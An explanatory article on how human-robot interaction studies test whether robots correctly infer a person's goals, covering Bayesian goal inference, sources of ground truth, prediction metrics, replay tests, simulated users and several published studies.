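# How human-robot interaction studies test whether a robot has understood what a person wants

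## What the robot infers, and what counts as being right

Human-robot interaction research studies robots that work with and around people. A robot often has to act before anyone has told it what the person wants, and much of the field's work concerns this problem. Researchers write programs that use movements, glances, words or corrections to estimate what the person wants, then run studies to check whether the estimate was right.

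Suppose a person setting a table with a robot arm reaches towards a cup and a phone that lie close together, while the robot has to choose its next object. If she wants the cup, the robot should fetch something else. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar table-setting scene to explain why the robot should work out early which object the person will take. Otherwise, it may get in her way or injure her.

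Her *goal* is the outcome she is trying to reach now, which is to have the cup in her hand. *Intention* is a looser word. In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a survey of psychology and robotics, Bütepage and Kragic (2017) describe someone who reaches for the sugar to bake a pie, and bakes the pie to give it to a friend. All of these are intentions, on different time scales. A robot mostly needs the one with the shortest time scale, because it predicts the next movement, so "intention inference" usually means estimating the current goal from what a person does, looks at or says.

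A *preference* is how a person ranks outcomes and ways of reaching them, beyond the goal of the moment. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who tells a robot that she wants oatmeal for breakfast. Her request gives the robot a rough goal but doesn't specify milk or water, the toppings, or the order of the steps. A robot stores preferences as a *reward function*, a formula that scores outcomes. It might subtract one point for every second she waits and five for every time the robot's arm passes over her plate. A goal can also be written as a very simple reward function that gives one point for having the cup in hand and none for anything else.

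### Bayesian goal inference

The standard method starts with a list of candidate goals and assigns each a probability. The robot's *belief* is the set of these probabilities at a given moment. The program needs a starting belief, called the prior, before the hand moves. Designers with no better information make all goals equally likely, as Ghose and colleagues do for the 30 meals in their cooking task.

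Next comes the likelihood: how probable is the observed movement if she wants the cup, and how probable if she wants the phone? To answer, the program needs a model of how people act on their goals. The usual choice is the *noisy-rationality model*, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people usually but not always choose actions that serve their goal:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value)

"Value" measures how well the action serves the goal. Liu and colleagues compute it from the distance between person and target, so a movement that ends nearer the cup has a higher value when the cup is the goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get a probability, the program divides the expression by its sum over all the movements she could have made. This sum is called the normaliser.

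The number β measures how closely people stick to the best action. At β = 0, every action has the same probability whatever the goal, so her movements carry no information and the robot's belief stays at the prior. When β is very large, the model gives the best action a probability close to 1, and one detour can reduce the probability of the true goal to almost zero.

In the last step, Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next movement.

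Suppose the only candidates are the cup and the phone, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. Each movement of the hand adds 0.5 more value for the cup than for the phone, β is 2, and the two normalisers are equal. Each movement is therefore exp(2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.72 times as probable under "cup" as under "phone". After one movement, the belief in the cup is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.73. After two, the ratio is 7.39 to 1 and the belief is 0.88. After three, the ratio is 20.1 to 1 and the belief is 0.95.

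The choice of β matters a good deal. With β = 10, a single movement would have taken the belief to 0.993. If her first movement instead swings the other way to get around a jug, it adds 0.5 more value for the phone. At β = 2, the belief in the cup then drops to 0.27, and two movements towards the cup bring it back to 0.73. At β = 10, it drops to 0.007, and a robot that acts on its best guess will probably reach for the cup at the same moment as she does.

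The calculation rests on further assumptions that do not hold in real interactions, including that the evidence comes from the person alone. In *shared autonomy*, a person and a program control one robot together, the person perhaps with a joystick and the program assisting towards the goal it infers. Many methods infer that goal only from where the robot's hand started and where it is now. Javdani and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, point out that the program itself moved the hand part of the way, towards whatever goal it already rated as likely. These methods therefore treat the program's own movement as evidence for that goal and rate it as even more likely. Javdani and colleagues instead count only the joystick commands as evidence.

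Another assumption is that the true goal is on the list. If she wants the napkin but the program's list contains only the cup and the phone, it will divide all the probability between those two and may assign nearly all of it to one. To avoid this, *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list with a language model that proposes candidate goals and revises them as the person acts and speaks.

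The goal also has to stay the same throughout a task, an assumption that Ghose and colleagues state explicitly in their 2026 work. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (2022) describes treating intention as one fixed variable as the normal practice, and instead uses intentions on several levels that can change over time. Treating intention as fixed can lead to premature convergence, where the robot becomes too certain of one goal too early. In the example above, ten movements towards the cup make the odds about 22,000 to 1 in its favour. If she then decides to answer the phone, she has to make ten equally clear movements towards it before the robot considers the two goals equally likely again.

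### Where the "true" goal comes from

Researchers can't observe a person's intention, only behaviour such as a hand movement or an answer to a question. To score a robot's belief about what the person wants, they have to use something observable as the *ground truth* in place of the intention. They do this in four ways.

**The experimenter assigns the goal.** Javdani and colleagues put a canteen, a block and a cup in front of a robot arm, and each of their 10 participants steered the arm to every object once with each of two control methods, in random order. The experimenter therefore knows the right answer on every trial, but the participants don't decide what they want. A person who has just heard "the block" has no reason to hesitate or change her mind, and her movements may be cleaner than they would be at home. Participants can also mishear or forget an instruction, and a robot that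 correctly infers the object they are aiming for is then marked wrong. The goal is most certain when the participant belongs to the research team. In the 2026 cooking study, one of the researchers played the human in the tests with the physical robot, so the goal was certain to be a kale and tomato smoothie, but those tests don't show how an ordinary cook would have behaved.

**The person declares the goal.** In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants clicked on the task they wanted to do next, and a cartoon figure travelled there on a screen while the robot tried to guess the destination. The click unambiguously records the participant's own choice at the moment of decision. But the researchers designed the figure's motion. They animated it along a curve that first bent to one side, partly because people seldom walk in straight lines and partly because a straight path would have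 made the guess too easy. The study's error rate therefore depends on the curve they drew. Spoken declarations have a different weakness, since people leave things out or have not made up their minds. "I want a quick Italian dinner", an example from the 2025 paper by Ghose and colleagues, is sincere but fits several dishes.

**One way to label the goal is by the completed action.** If a person's hand closes on a cup, the cup was the goal. Bütepage and Kragic report that some roboticists define intention as the final outcome of an action, such as the place where an object ends up. This definition is easy to apply and suits tabletop tasks like the one in *Bayesian Intention for Enhanced Human Robot Collaboration* (2024), where the person grabs a banana or the milk and the robot takes what is left. But the outcome can differ from what the person wanted, because people knock things over and pick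 up the wrong cup. If they change their minds partway through, the final outcome still labels the whole movement, so a robot that correctly read the first half counts as wrong for that half. Worse, the robot can alter the outcome. If it takes the cup a person wanted, she may settle for a glass, and researchers will then record the glass as her original goal.

**An observer labels the goal** by watching a recording and writing down what the person seemed to want. This may be the only option for long recordings of ordinary activity. But the observer is making the same kind of inference as the robot, from much the same evidence, often after seeing how the scene ended. High agreement between two observers shows that the movement was easy to interpret, but both can still be wrong about what the person wanted. A robot trained on their labels will learn their mistakes.

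Whatever the source of the label, researchers also have to decide how specific it should be. In one of the 2026 cooking trials, the goal was a nut and chocolate parfait, but the robot confused it with the version that also contains fruit and fetched strawberries and blueberries. If the label had been just "parfait", the same belief would have been correct. Ghose and colleagues report both whether the robot's best guess was right and whether the true recipe was among its top three, which only partly solves the problem.

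### Belief, teamwork and the feeling of being understood

Researchers can judge a robot's understanding in three ways, and the results do not always agree. They can check whether the robot's belief matched the ground truth, using any of several prediction metrics. They can measure whether the joint task took less time, fewer steps or less effort. They can also ask whether the person felt understood, usually with a questionnaire.

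Liu and colleagues measured all of these with 196 online participants, who each worked with three robots in turn. The first robot kept to its initial plan unless the plan became impossible. The second, called reactive, re-planned only after the person had arrived at a task. The third, called predictive, tried to predict the person's destination while they were still on their way. It used Bayesian inference for half the participants and was given the true goal when the participant clicked for the other half. This second version is an *oracle condition*, which lets researchers measure the effect of wrong guesses.

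The Bayesian robot held a wrong belief in about 27% of timesteps, and in as many as 41% on the hardest layout. But teams with it finished a round 0.47 seconds sooner than teams with the reactive robot, and participants rated it 0.91 points higher on a seven-point scale. A robot with perfect knowledge of the goal saved a further 0.34 seconds and was rated a further 0.36 points higher. A robot that is wrong about a quarter of the time can therefore be a clearly better partner than one that doesn't try to predict. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to constant re-planning, which lets the robot drop a bad guess before it does much harm. In this game, a bad guess wastes a fraction of a second, and there is no reason to expect the same tolerance for error when a robot is pouring hot water.

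The 2026 cooking study by Ghose and colleagues shows, although with simulated people, that a robot can identify what a person wants and still help inefficiently, or help more efficiently while identifying it poorly. The study's planner weighs two aims, choosing actions that suit many recipes and choosing actions expected to change the robot's belief about the recipe. With only the first aim, the robot identified the recipe well but wasted steps because it kept avoiding the specific work the dish required. With only the second, it wasted fewer steps but was poor at identifying the recipe. Ranking the two versions by either outcome alone would therefore give the wrong order for the other.

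The feeling of being understood is the hardest of the three to interpret. Liu and colleagues' questionnaire included the statement that the robot "perceived accurately what my goals were", along with statements about trust, capability and fluency (how well the human and robot coordinate the timing of their actions). The differences between the robots looked similar on every scale. Participants may have noticed which robot read them correctly, or they may have liked the faster robot and rated it higher on everything. Javdani and colleagues asked participants to rate "I felt in control" separately from "The robot did what I wanted", which is sensible because a robot can deliver the right cup without the person feeling in control.

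### Why value alignment researchers took up robotics

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system's objectives match those of the people it serves. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) argue that the short-term problem of a robot working out what its user wants is coupled with the long-term problem of advanced systems taking in human values. They predict that progress on the first will inform the second. In robotics, unlike in discussions of human values in general, the inferred objective leads to an action, so one can check whether the person got what she wanted, such as a bowl of soup.

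*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is the formal starting point, and it proposed the method in its title as a definition of the alignment problem. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using it for alignment. A robot that copies the reward function of someone who wants coffee in the morning will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. And a person who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it badly, because she does not show it where the spare beans are or what to do when the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

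They therefore describe a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, on both players' actions, and on a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The human learns θ at the start, while the robot has only a prior over it. Both then act, observe each other's actions and collect rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The rules don't require teaching or learning, but both emerge because the human earns more when the robot is well informed.

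For example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She acts first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Let θ be 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot, assuming expert behaviour and starting from a uniform prior, infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that she does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas an expert who ignores the robot does so only when θ is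 exactly 0.5.

People who know that a robot is learning from them therefore have a reason to behave differently from people who don't, and a method that passes a test on one kind of behaviour may fail on the other. In the same paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations with 500 randomly drawn reward functions and measured the robot's error in three ways, including regret (the value a person loses because the robot acted on inferred preferences). Demonstrations designed to teach beat expert ones on every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another. Whether a robot has inferred a whole reward function correctly can therefore depend on the measure used.

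The original solution assumes that human and robot can agree on a perfect joint strategy beforehand, which real people cannot do. Fisac and colleagues replaced the ideal human with the noisily rational one. In their version the human is *pedagogic*, meaning that the value in the exponent now includes the effect of her action on the robot's belief, so she tends to choose actions that inform it. The robot is *pragmatic*, meaning that it assumes she chooses her actions this way when it interprets them. For example, she wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad, and at her second turn she waits. A robot that interprets her actions literally learns too little from this and carries on with the wrong dish. Given the same actions, the pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted salad would have added spinach at that point, and it switches to soup.

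With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard inverse reinforcement learning. At β = 1, where the human acts almost erratically, the rates were 29% and 24%. Fisac and colleagues computed these rates without participants, using a modelled human who behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts, so they show what the scheme could achieve if people behaved that way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later made much larger games of this kind solvable. In those solutions too, the human teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

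Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot's assumption about the person is wrong. Suppose a robot is trying to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed, and initially considers both answers equally likely. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, sees her on the pavement, it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and this certainty is unjustified if she was merely walking. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with shared rewards, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The proof requires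 only that each robot responds optimally to the human it assumes, and that teaching helps when the learner is literal.

They then used demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some carrying a penalty. The results matched the theory in one respect, since treating literal people as teachers was clearly the worse mistake. But the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, who should have suited it perfectly. These people believed that their learner was another person, so the result may differ for people teaching a machine. Milli and Dragan suspect that individuals differ in how much they teach, and that this hurts the pedagogic robot more. Letting the robot estimate this for each person made no difference. They also found that a model which predicts people's actions more accurately can still leave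 the robot with a worse estimate of what those people want.

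## Tests on recorded human behaviour

The easiest way to check whether a robot can infer goals is a *replay test*, which uses recordings of people. Researchers record people acting with a known goal, such as reaching for a cup, and label each recording with that goal. They then give the inference method the first fraction of a second of a recording, then gradually more, as though it were happening live, and compare its estimate of the goal with the label each time.

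When two methods are tested on the same recordings, neither gets a person who is easier to read. Researchers can also repeat the test after every change to the program, with no risk to anyone. They must make sure that the method's guess at each moment uses only data recorded up to that moment. It's easy to break this rule by accident, for instance by smoothing a hand's path with a filter that includes later positions in its average.

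### Prediction metrics

Take the woman at the table again, who wants the cup and not the phone. Suppose a recording of her reach has ten steps, she touches the cup at the tenth, and the robot's belief in the cup develops like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the cup | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

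The robot's final guess is right, so a study that scored only final answers would give it full marks. Scored at every step, its *accuracy* is 7 out of 10, because it favours the phone at steps 2 and 3 and its tie at step 1 counts here as wrong.

Accuracy gives every step the same weight, although an early correct guess is more useful than a late one. *Time to correct prediction* measures when the robot's best guess becomes correct. Some researchers use the first correct guess, while others use the first correct guess that the robot never changes afterwards. Here, both definitions give step 4.

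A belief of 0.6 may be too weak to act on, so designers often set a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot commits to a goal at step 7 and has three steps left before the person acts. If it needs four steps to move its arm out of her way, the prediction is correct but too late. A threshold of 0.7 would leave it five steps, but over many recordings it would probably also commit to the wrong goal more often.

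*Stability* is the share of time after the first correct prediction that the prediction is correct. In this recording it is 100%, even though the belief falls to 0.55 at step 6. A robot that acts whenever its belief is at least 0.6 would start at step 4, stop at step 6 and start again at step 7, which would irritate a person working beside it.

*Log loss* uses the probabilities themselves. At each step, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the robot gave to the true goal, so lower is better. It is 0.69 at step 1, 0.92 at step 2 and 0.03 at step 10, with a mean of about 0.43. A robot that stayed at 0.5 throughout would average 0.69. Confident mistakes raise log loss sharply. If the beliefs at steps 2 and 3 had both been 0.01, the accuracy, timing and stability would be the same, but the mean log loss would be 1.18, which is worse than the 0.69 for a robot that stayed at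 0.5.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated robot assigns 0.8 to a goal, that goal should be the true one about 80% of the time. Researchers need many recordings to check this. Poor calibration makes the threshold unreliable, because an overconfident robot will reach 0.8 early and then be wrong more than 20% of the time.

When some goals are much rarer than others, a useless method can still have high accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 recordings show a reach for the cup and 10 show a reach for the phone. A robot that always guesses the cup is 90% accurate. A second robot guesses the phone 12 times and is right 6 times, so it is also 90% accurate. Its *precision* for the phone, the share of its phone guesses that were right, is 6/12, or 0.5. Its *recall* for the phone, the share of actual phone reaches that it identified, is 6/10,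 or 0.6, while the first robot's is 0. The *F1 score* combines precision and recall, and for the second robot it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55.

These figures hold only if the belief is available immediately. If the program has a *computing delay* of two steps, the belief of 0.8 based on step 7 is not available until step 9, and the robot has one step left instead of three.

### What counts as correct

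In *GUIDER*, Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) report several of these metrics for a teleoperated robot arm, which a person steers directly. Their inference program, also called GUIDER, builds its own list of possible goals instead of needing one in advance. It uses a camera above the gripper to find objects that stand out and that the gripper could grasp. As the arm moves, the program raises the probability of the objects that fit the arm's approach and lowers the probability of the others. The team had already tested the program in simulation and wanted to know whether it would also work on data from a real robot.

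One operator steered the arm with a joystick, watching video on a monitor because the arm itself was out of sight. The operator followed a given series of steps, so the experimenters knew each goal. There were three scenarios with 20 manipulation steps in all:

- making tea, with one of three similar tea bags and then a water container to grasp (three trials, six steps)
- fetching two similar packs of medicine (four trials, eight steps)
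- putting scattered belongings into a bag and closing it (one trial, six steps).

Before each step, the operator held the arm still for 10 seconds while the program analysed the scene. The robot gave no assistance. Afterwards, the team replayed the recordings to GUIDER with their original timing.

The right object was among GUIDER's candidates in all 20 steps. On average, GUIDER took 3.7 seconds to reach a confident prediction, which left 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp the object. Mean stability was 96.4%.

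The first result, 20 out of 20, measures only whether the vision software found the object. A step counted as a success if the target was anywhere in the candidate set, whatever its rank, so a program that listed everything on the table would have scored the same. GUIDER also fixes that set before it starts using the arm's movement as evidence.

The timing and stability figures are stricter because the predicted target had to be the true one. But Kenny and colleagues define a confident prediction as the first "sustained correct prediction", with no minimum probability or duration. In the third tea-bag step, the program made its confident prediction at 0.0 seconds and was then right for only 67.4% of the remaining time. It also made confident predictions at 0.0 seconds in two other steps. The program can't have based these three predictions on the operator's movement, and a random choice among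 three similar tea bags would be right a third of the time.

The 49.6-second margin depends heavily on how slow the task was. The operator needed 53 seconds on average to attempt a grasp, working by joystick through video images with conservative speed limits on the arm. The margin was widest in the tea scenario, mainly because the handle of the water container was hard to grasp. The 3.7 seconds also exclude the initial analysis of the scene, which took 4.9 seconds and fitted into the 10-second pause. If the analysis had started only when the arm moved, the prediction would have come after about 8.6 seconds. That is still early for this operator, but a person reaching with her own hand would have finished long before then.

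The sample is also small. A method with a true success rate of 83% would succeed on all 20 steps about once in 40 runs, so the result is compatible with a rate that low even if the steps were independent. The steps were not independent, because one operator performed all of them, often with the same objects. Kenny and colleagues present the work as a study of technical feasibility, which is about as much as the data can support.

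### How early a movement reveals the goal

The time margins are much smaller in ordinary manual work. *Human intention recognition by deep LSTM and transformer networks* (2025), from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, studies a task from car starter production. A worker and a robot place copper rings into a casting model with four slots, and the robot has to work out which slot the worker is heading for so that it can use another. The researchers instructed people to carry an object from a starting area to one of the slots, filmed them with a depth camera, and labelled each of the 215 recordings with the slot where the object ended up.

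The researchers then trained neural networks to predict the slot from the path of the index finger. The best was an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one measurement at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. *Human intention recognition by deep LSTM and transformer networks* reports that its accuracy was about 46% after 40% of the movement, 92% after 70%, and nearly 100% at the end, compared with 25% for random guessing among four slots. The final accuracy is the least informative because each recording stops when the hand reaches a slot, and by then simply measuring distance would give the answer. The researchers attribute correct predictions at the very start mostly to luck.

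If a reach takes 1.5 seconds, the robot has 0.45 seconds left to change course after 70% of the movement, enough time for about seven more predictions at the system's rate of 15 per second. The robot also can't tell when 70% of the movement is over, because the length of a reach isn't known until it ends. In use, it would have to act on the probabilities the network assigns to its predictions, so the network's calibration matters as well as its accuracy.

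The researchers trained the networks with log loss but gave later steps more weight. This is reasonable because the first part of a reach contains little information about its target. However, it also means training does less to improve early predictions, which would give the robot the most time to respond.

An accuracy score can also count errors that do not change what the robot does. In the live version of the system, the robot switches to the farthest slot whenever the predicted slot is the same as its own or next to it. If the worker and the robot are both heading for slot 1 and the network wrongly predicts slot 2, the robot moves to slot 4, as it would have with the right prediction. The researchers report that the live system improved safety and efficiency, but they support this with a demonstration rather than a comparison of people working with and without the predictions.

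A person's gaze often reveals their goal before their hand does. According to *Gaze-based intention estimation*, a review of work in psychology and robotics, the eyes are typically 0.5 to 1 second ahead of the hand when people handle objects. People look mostly at things they need for the task, seldom at their own hand, and they fixate an object until just before they grasp it. In a 1.5-second reach, a robot that read the gaze correctly could therefore identify the target with a third to two thirds of the movement left.

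Gaze creates a problem for scoring, however, because people may look at the next object before their hand has finished with the current one. A robot that relies on gaze will then predict the next goal while the label still gives the current one, and a replay test will count the prediction as a mistake.

### New recordings or new people

Researchers who train a method on recordings have to test it on different ones. If the same person appears in both the training and the test data, a network can benefit from having learned that person's habits, such as swinging wide or slowing down early. Its score then shows how well it would do on further recordings of the same people. To find out how well it would do with a stranger, researchers have to split the data by person, keeping every recording of some people out of the training data.

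The Slovenian researchers split their data at random by recording, five times. They also enlarged each part with altered copies, varying the start, end and duration of the movement and adding noise. Each test set had 235 movements, but the five test sets did not overlap and there were only 215 real recordings, so a test set could include at most 43 of them on average. The 92% is therefore based on much less human behaviour than a reader might assume from the figure of 235, and a new worker with an unusual way of reaching could well lower it.

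*HINT-Bench* (Bo, Garrell Zulueta and Sanfeliu, 2025) lets researchers compare methods on a shared benchmark of 300 training episodes and 300 test episodes. Bo and colleagues cut the test episodes into snapshots at distances of 1 to 5 metres and at times of 1 to 9 seconds, so everyone tests early prediction at the same points. Their software computes accuracy, precision, recall, F1, mean time to correct prediction, computing delay and resistance to noise. They used it to compare six existing approaches based on movement paths or body posture.

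The behaviour in the simulation comes from three artificial agents, which Bo and colleagues trained to be collaborative, neutral or adversarial. The labels are unusually certain because the researchers know what they trained each agent to do. But adding episodes only shows the same three agents in new situations, so a method could do well by learning their quirks without being able to recognise a hospital visitor's intentions.

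These labels also describe a general attitude towards the robot, whereas the labels in the assembly task describe where an object should go. *The human intention. A taxonomy attempt and its applications to robotics* (Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu, 2026) points out that robotics has no generally accepted definition of intention and that researchers often equate it with a specific task goal. Two studies can both report "intention recognition accuracy" but test quite different abilities.

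### When the robot has to put the goal into words

A robot in a home can't rely on having only four slots to choose between. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) therefore built a system for open-vocabulary intention recognition, which describes the person's goal in free text. One video-language model proposes up to five possible intentions from a video clip, and a second model picks the most plausible.

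The dataset from *IntentQA* (2023), used for training and testing, pairs videos with questions about why people do things. The same action can have different explanations depending on the setting. Someone who points to a cup probably wants water if the cup is on a restaurant table, but probably wants the cup cleaned if it is in a sink full of dirty dishes. Each question comes with five answers, one of them correct. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk checked that the questions concerned physical actions that people really performed in the videos, so the labels are the judgements of observers.

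Given the five possible answers, the selection model of Rahimi and colleagues chose correctly in 85.15% of test cases and 79.93% of validation cases. People scored 78.49% on the test set. A GPT language model given only the text, without the video, scored 51.55%, while random guessing would give 20%. Much of the task can evidently be solved from the wording of the questions and answers, so a fair measure of the video's contribution should start from about 52%. A model trained on thousands of such questions can also learn how their writers tend to phrase a correct answer, which may partly explain why this one outscored people. A later journal version of *IntentQA* warns that standard metrics may overestimate ability because of biases in the dataset, and adds altered versions of the material to measure how far performance drops.

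Results were much weaker when the system had no answer options to choose from, which is the situation it was designed for. Rahimi and colleagues tested this by comparing the generated text with the reference answer. On the test set, the two-stage system scored 19.2 out of 100 for shared words, compared with 13.2 for a similar model trained to answer directly and 19.8 for the same kind of model with no extra training. The model with no extra training also scored higher on the other three measures of similarity, with its clearest lead (41 against 35) on one that compares the meaning of whole sentences. On the test set, the two-stage method avoided some of the loss caused by training the model to answer directly, but it did not improve on the model it started from.

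A score of 19 is hard to interpret because it depends on shared words. If the reference is "give me water" and the program writes "ask for a drink", the two share no words, although a robot acting on either would do the same thing. "Give me space" shares two of the reference's three words but would send the robot away. Every system scored between 85 and 89 on another measure, which compares words in context, so that measure barely distinguished them. A better test for a robot would be whether the description leads to the right action, but a collection of videos contains no robot action to check.

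The scores also don't measure how early the system recognises an intention. Many of the questions require the system to explain something the clip shows in full. The gaze review distinguishes recognising a completed action from predicting one still in progress, and a robot needs to predict in order to help.

### People in a recording cannot react

In a replay test, the robot's predictions have no effect on the person. Suppose the robot in the assembly task wrongly predicts that a worker is reaching for slot 4, and swings its arm towards slot 1, where she is going. In the recording, her hand continues smoothly to slot 1, and the network soon has enough data to correct its prediction. In a workshop, she would see the arm coming and might stop or switch to slot 2. Her movement would then be partly a response to the robot, and the training data contains no movements of that kind.

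A person's reaction can also help the robot. Someone who sees that the robot has misunderstood may wait, wave it away or exaggerate their next movement to make the goal obvious. The robot gets none of this help in a replay test, so the test may underestimate a method as well as overestimate it.

In teleoperation the effect is stronger still, because the person and the program move the same arm. Javdani and colleagues warn that a program may wrongly treat its own movement as evidence about the person. This could not happen in the GUIDER recordings, because the program never moved the arm. If GUIDER had begun to assist after 3.7 seconds, the operator might have reached the object much sooner, or let go of the joystick to see what the arm was doing. An unassisted operator took 49.6 seconds, and nobody knows how long an assisted one would take. Kenny and colleagues name a test with active assistance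 as the next step.

Researchers can build simulated scenarios that, unlike recordings, respond to the robot. *HRIBench* (2026) provides such scenarios, and its simulated data raised the success rate of a robot-control model called GR00T N1.5 on physical tasks from 10% to 43%. But the person who responds to the robot in these simulations is also a program.

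## Simulated partners, and what changed when real people took their place

A *simulated user* is a program that stands in for the person in a test. It can respond to what the robot does, unlike a recording. Researchers usually try an inference method on simulated users before they recruit anyone, mostly because they can run thousands of trials overnight, repeat a trial exactly after changing one line of the robot's program, and let the robot make mistakes that would injure a real person. They also know the true goal for certain, because they wrote it into the program.

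In exchange, they have to specify how the simulated person behaves, and the result of the test depends on that choice.

### One model on both sides of the test

The noisy-rationality model is the obvious choice for simulating a person, since the robot already contains it. Researchers pick a goal at random, use the model to generate movements, and pass these to the robot. The test is circular because the robot interprets the movements with the same model.

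In the earlier example with β at 2, the robot's belief in the cup was 0.73 after one movement towards it and 0.95 after three. If the same model generates the movements, and the only choice at each step is between the cup and the phone, a simulated woman who wants the cup moves towards it 73% of the time. The robot's guess after one movement will then be right in 73% of trials, and when three movements all go the same way, it will be right in 95%. This perfect calibration follows from Bayes' rule whenever the robot's prior and likelihood are the ones that produced the data. The result would be the same even if the model described real people badly, so the test can check the program but not whether people behave as the model assumes.

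A real woman in the simulated partner's place might move towards her target only 60% of the time, perhaps because a jug is in the way. After three movements in the same direction, the robot would still have a belief of 0.95 but would be right only 77% of the time. Its accuracy would be even lower if her detours took several movements in a row, as going around a jug would, because the model treats each movement as separate evidence.

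A matched simulation still has some use as an upper limit, because a method that fails when simulated people behave exactly as it assumes will not do better with real ones. Researchers can also make the test less circular by generating the behaviour with a different formula, data from real players or a language model. To find out whether that was enough, they have to replace the simulated person with a real one and see which results still hold.

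### From a simulation to 196 people

The online game of Liu and colleagues developed from an earlier simulation of the same method. The simulated human took the best available action with a fixed probability and otherwise acted at random. The robot's model instead assumed noisy rationality, where small mistakes are more common than large ones, so it did not quite match the behaviour the robot had to interpret. Despite this mismatch, Liu and colleagues doubted that the results would carry over to real people, because their behaviour is more complicated than a mix of optimal and random actions. A simulated human also can't report whether the robot was pleasant to work with.

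In the game, a person and a virtual robot have to complete five or six tasks scattered over a flat area as fast as possible. Either can complete a one-dot task by reaching it. A two-dot task needs both at once, so whoever arrives first has to wait. The robot calculates the fastest way to divide up the tasks and assumes the person will go along with it. When she doesn't, the fixed robot keeps to its plan for as long as it can, the reactive robot re-plans once she has reached a task, and the predictive robot re-plans while she is still on her way.

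This affected how often the person and the robot competed for the same one-dot task: 18.1% of the time with the fixed robot, 14.6% with the reactive robot, 8.6% with the Bayesian predictive robot, and 1.5% with the oracle version.

Every participant tried all three kinds of robot (a *within-subjects design*), but each met only one version of the predictive robot, because Liu and colleagues did not want anyone to keep track of four robots. The oracle robot, which had perfect inference, beat the reactive one by 0.69 seconds per round, and the Bayesian robot beat it by 0.47 seconds. The Bayesian robot therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain possible with perfect inference, despite being wrong in about 27% of timesteps.

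Comparing the two predictive robots directly puts the time lost to wrong inference at 0.34 seconds instead of 0.22. The estimates differ because the two groups were made up of different people, and the figures imply that the groups already differed by about 0.12 seconds with the reactive robot, which was identical for both. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, but it makes up about a third of the 0.34 seconds.

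The ratings show the opposite discrepancy. The oracle robot scores 0.36 points higher than the Bayesian one when the two are compared directly, but 0.53 points higher when each is measured against its own group's rating of the reactive robot. People who had met the oracle robot apparently rated the identical reactive robot slightly lower, and how often people chose the reactive robot as their favourite also differed significantly between the groups. A robot's rating therefore seems to depend partly on which others the person has tried. Money is unlikely to explain the ratings, because Liu and colleagues based their small bonus for fast rounds only on the times possible with the same robot, so nobody lost pay by having a slow partner.

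### The robot that understood less and did more

Liu and colleagues also counted how many of the 39 one-dot tasks the robot completed. They expected a robot with better inference to complete more. As expected, the reactive robot completed 1.2 more tasks than the fixed one, and the oracle robot completed 2.3 more than the reactive one. But the Bayesian robot completed 4.0 more than the reactive one and 1.7 more than the oracle, although its inference was worse than the oracle's and its team took longer.

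Liu and colleagues suspect that the wrong guesses themselves caused this. For example, a person might head for a two-dot task, which she needs help with, while the robot wrongly infers that she is heading for a nearby one-dot task. Since she could do that task alone, the robot does another one-dot task before joining her, which adds one to its count while she waits. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the differences were only a few tasks over the whole experiment.

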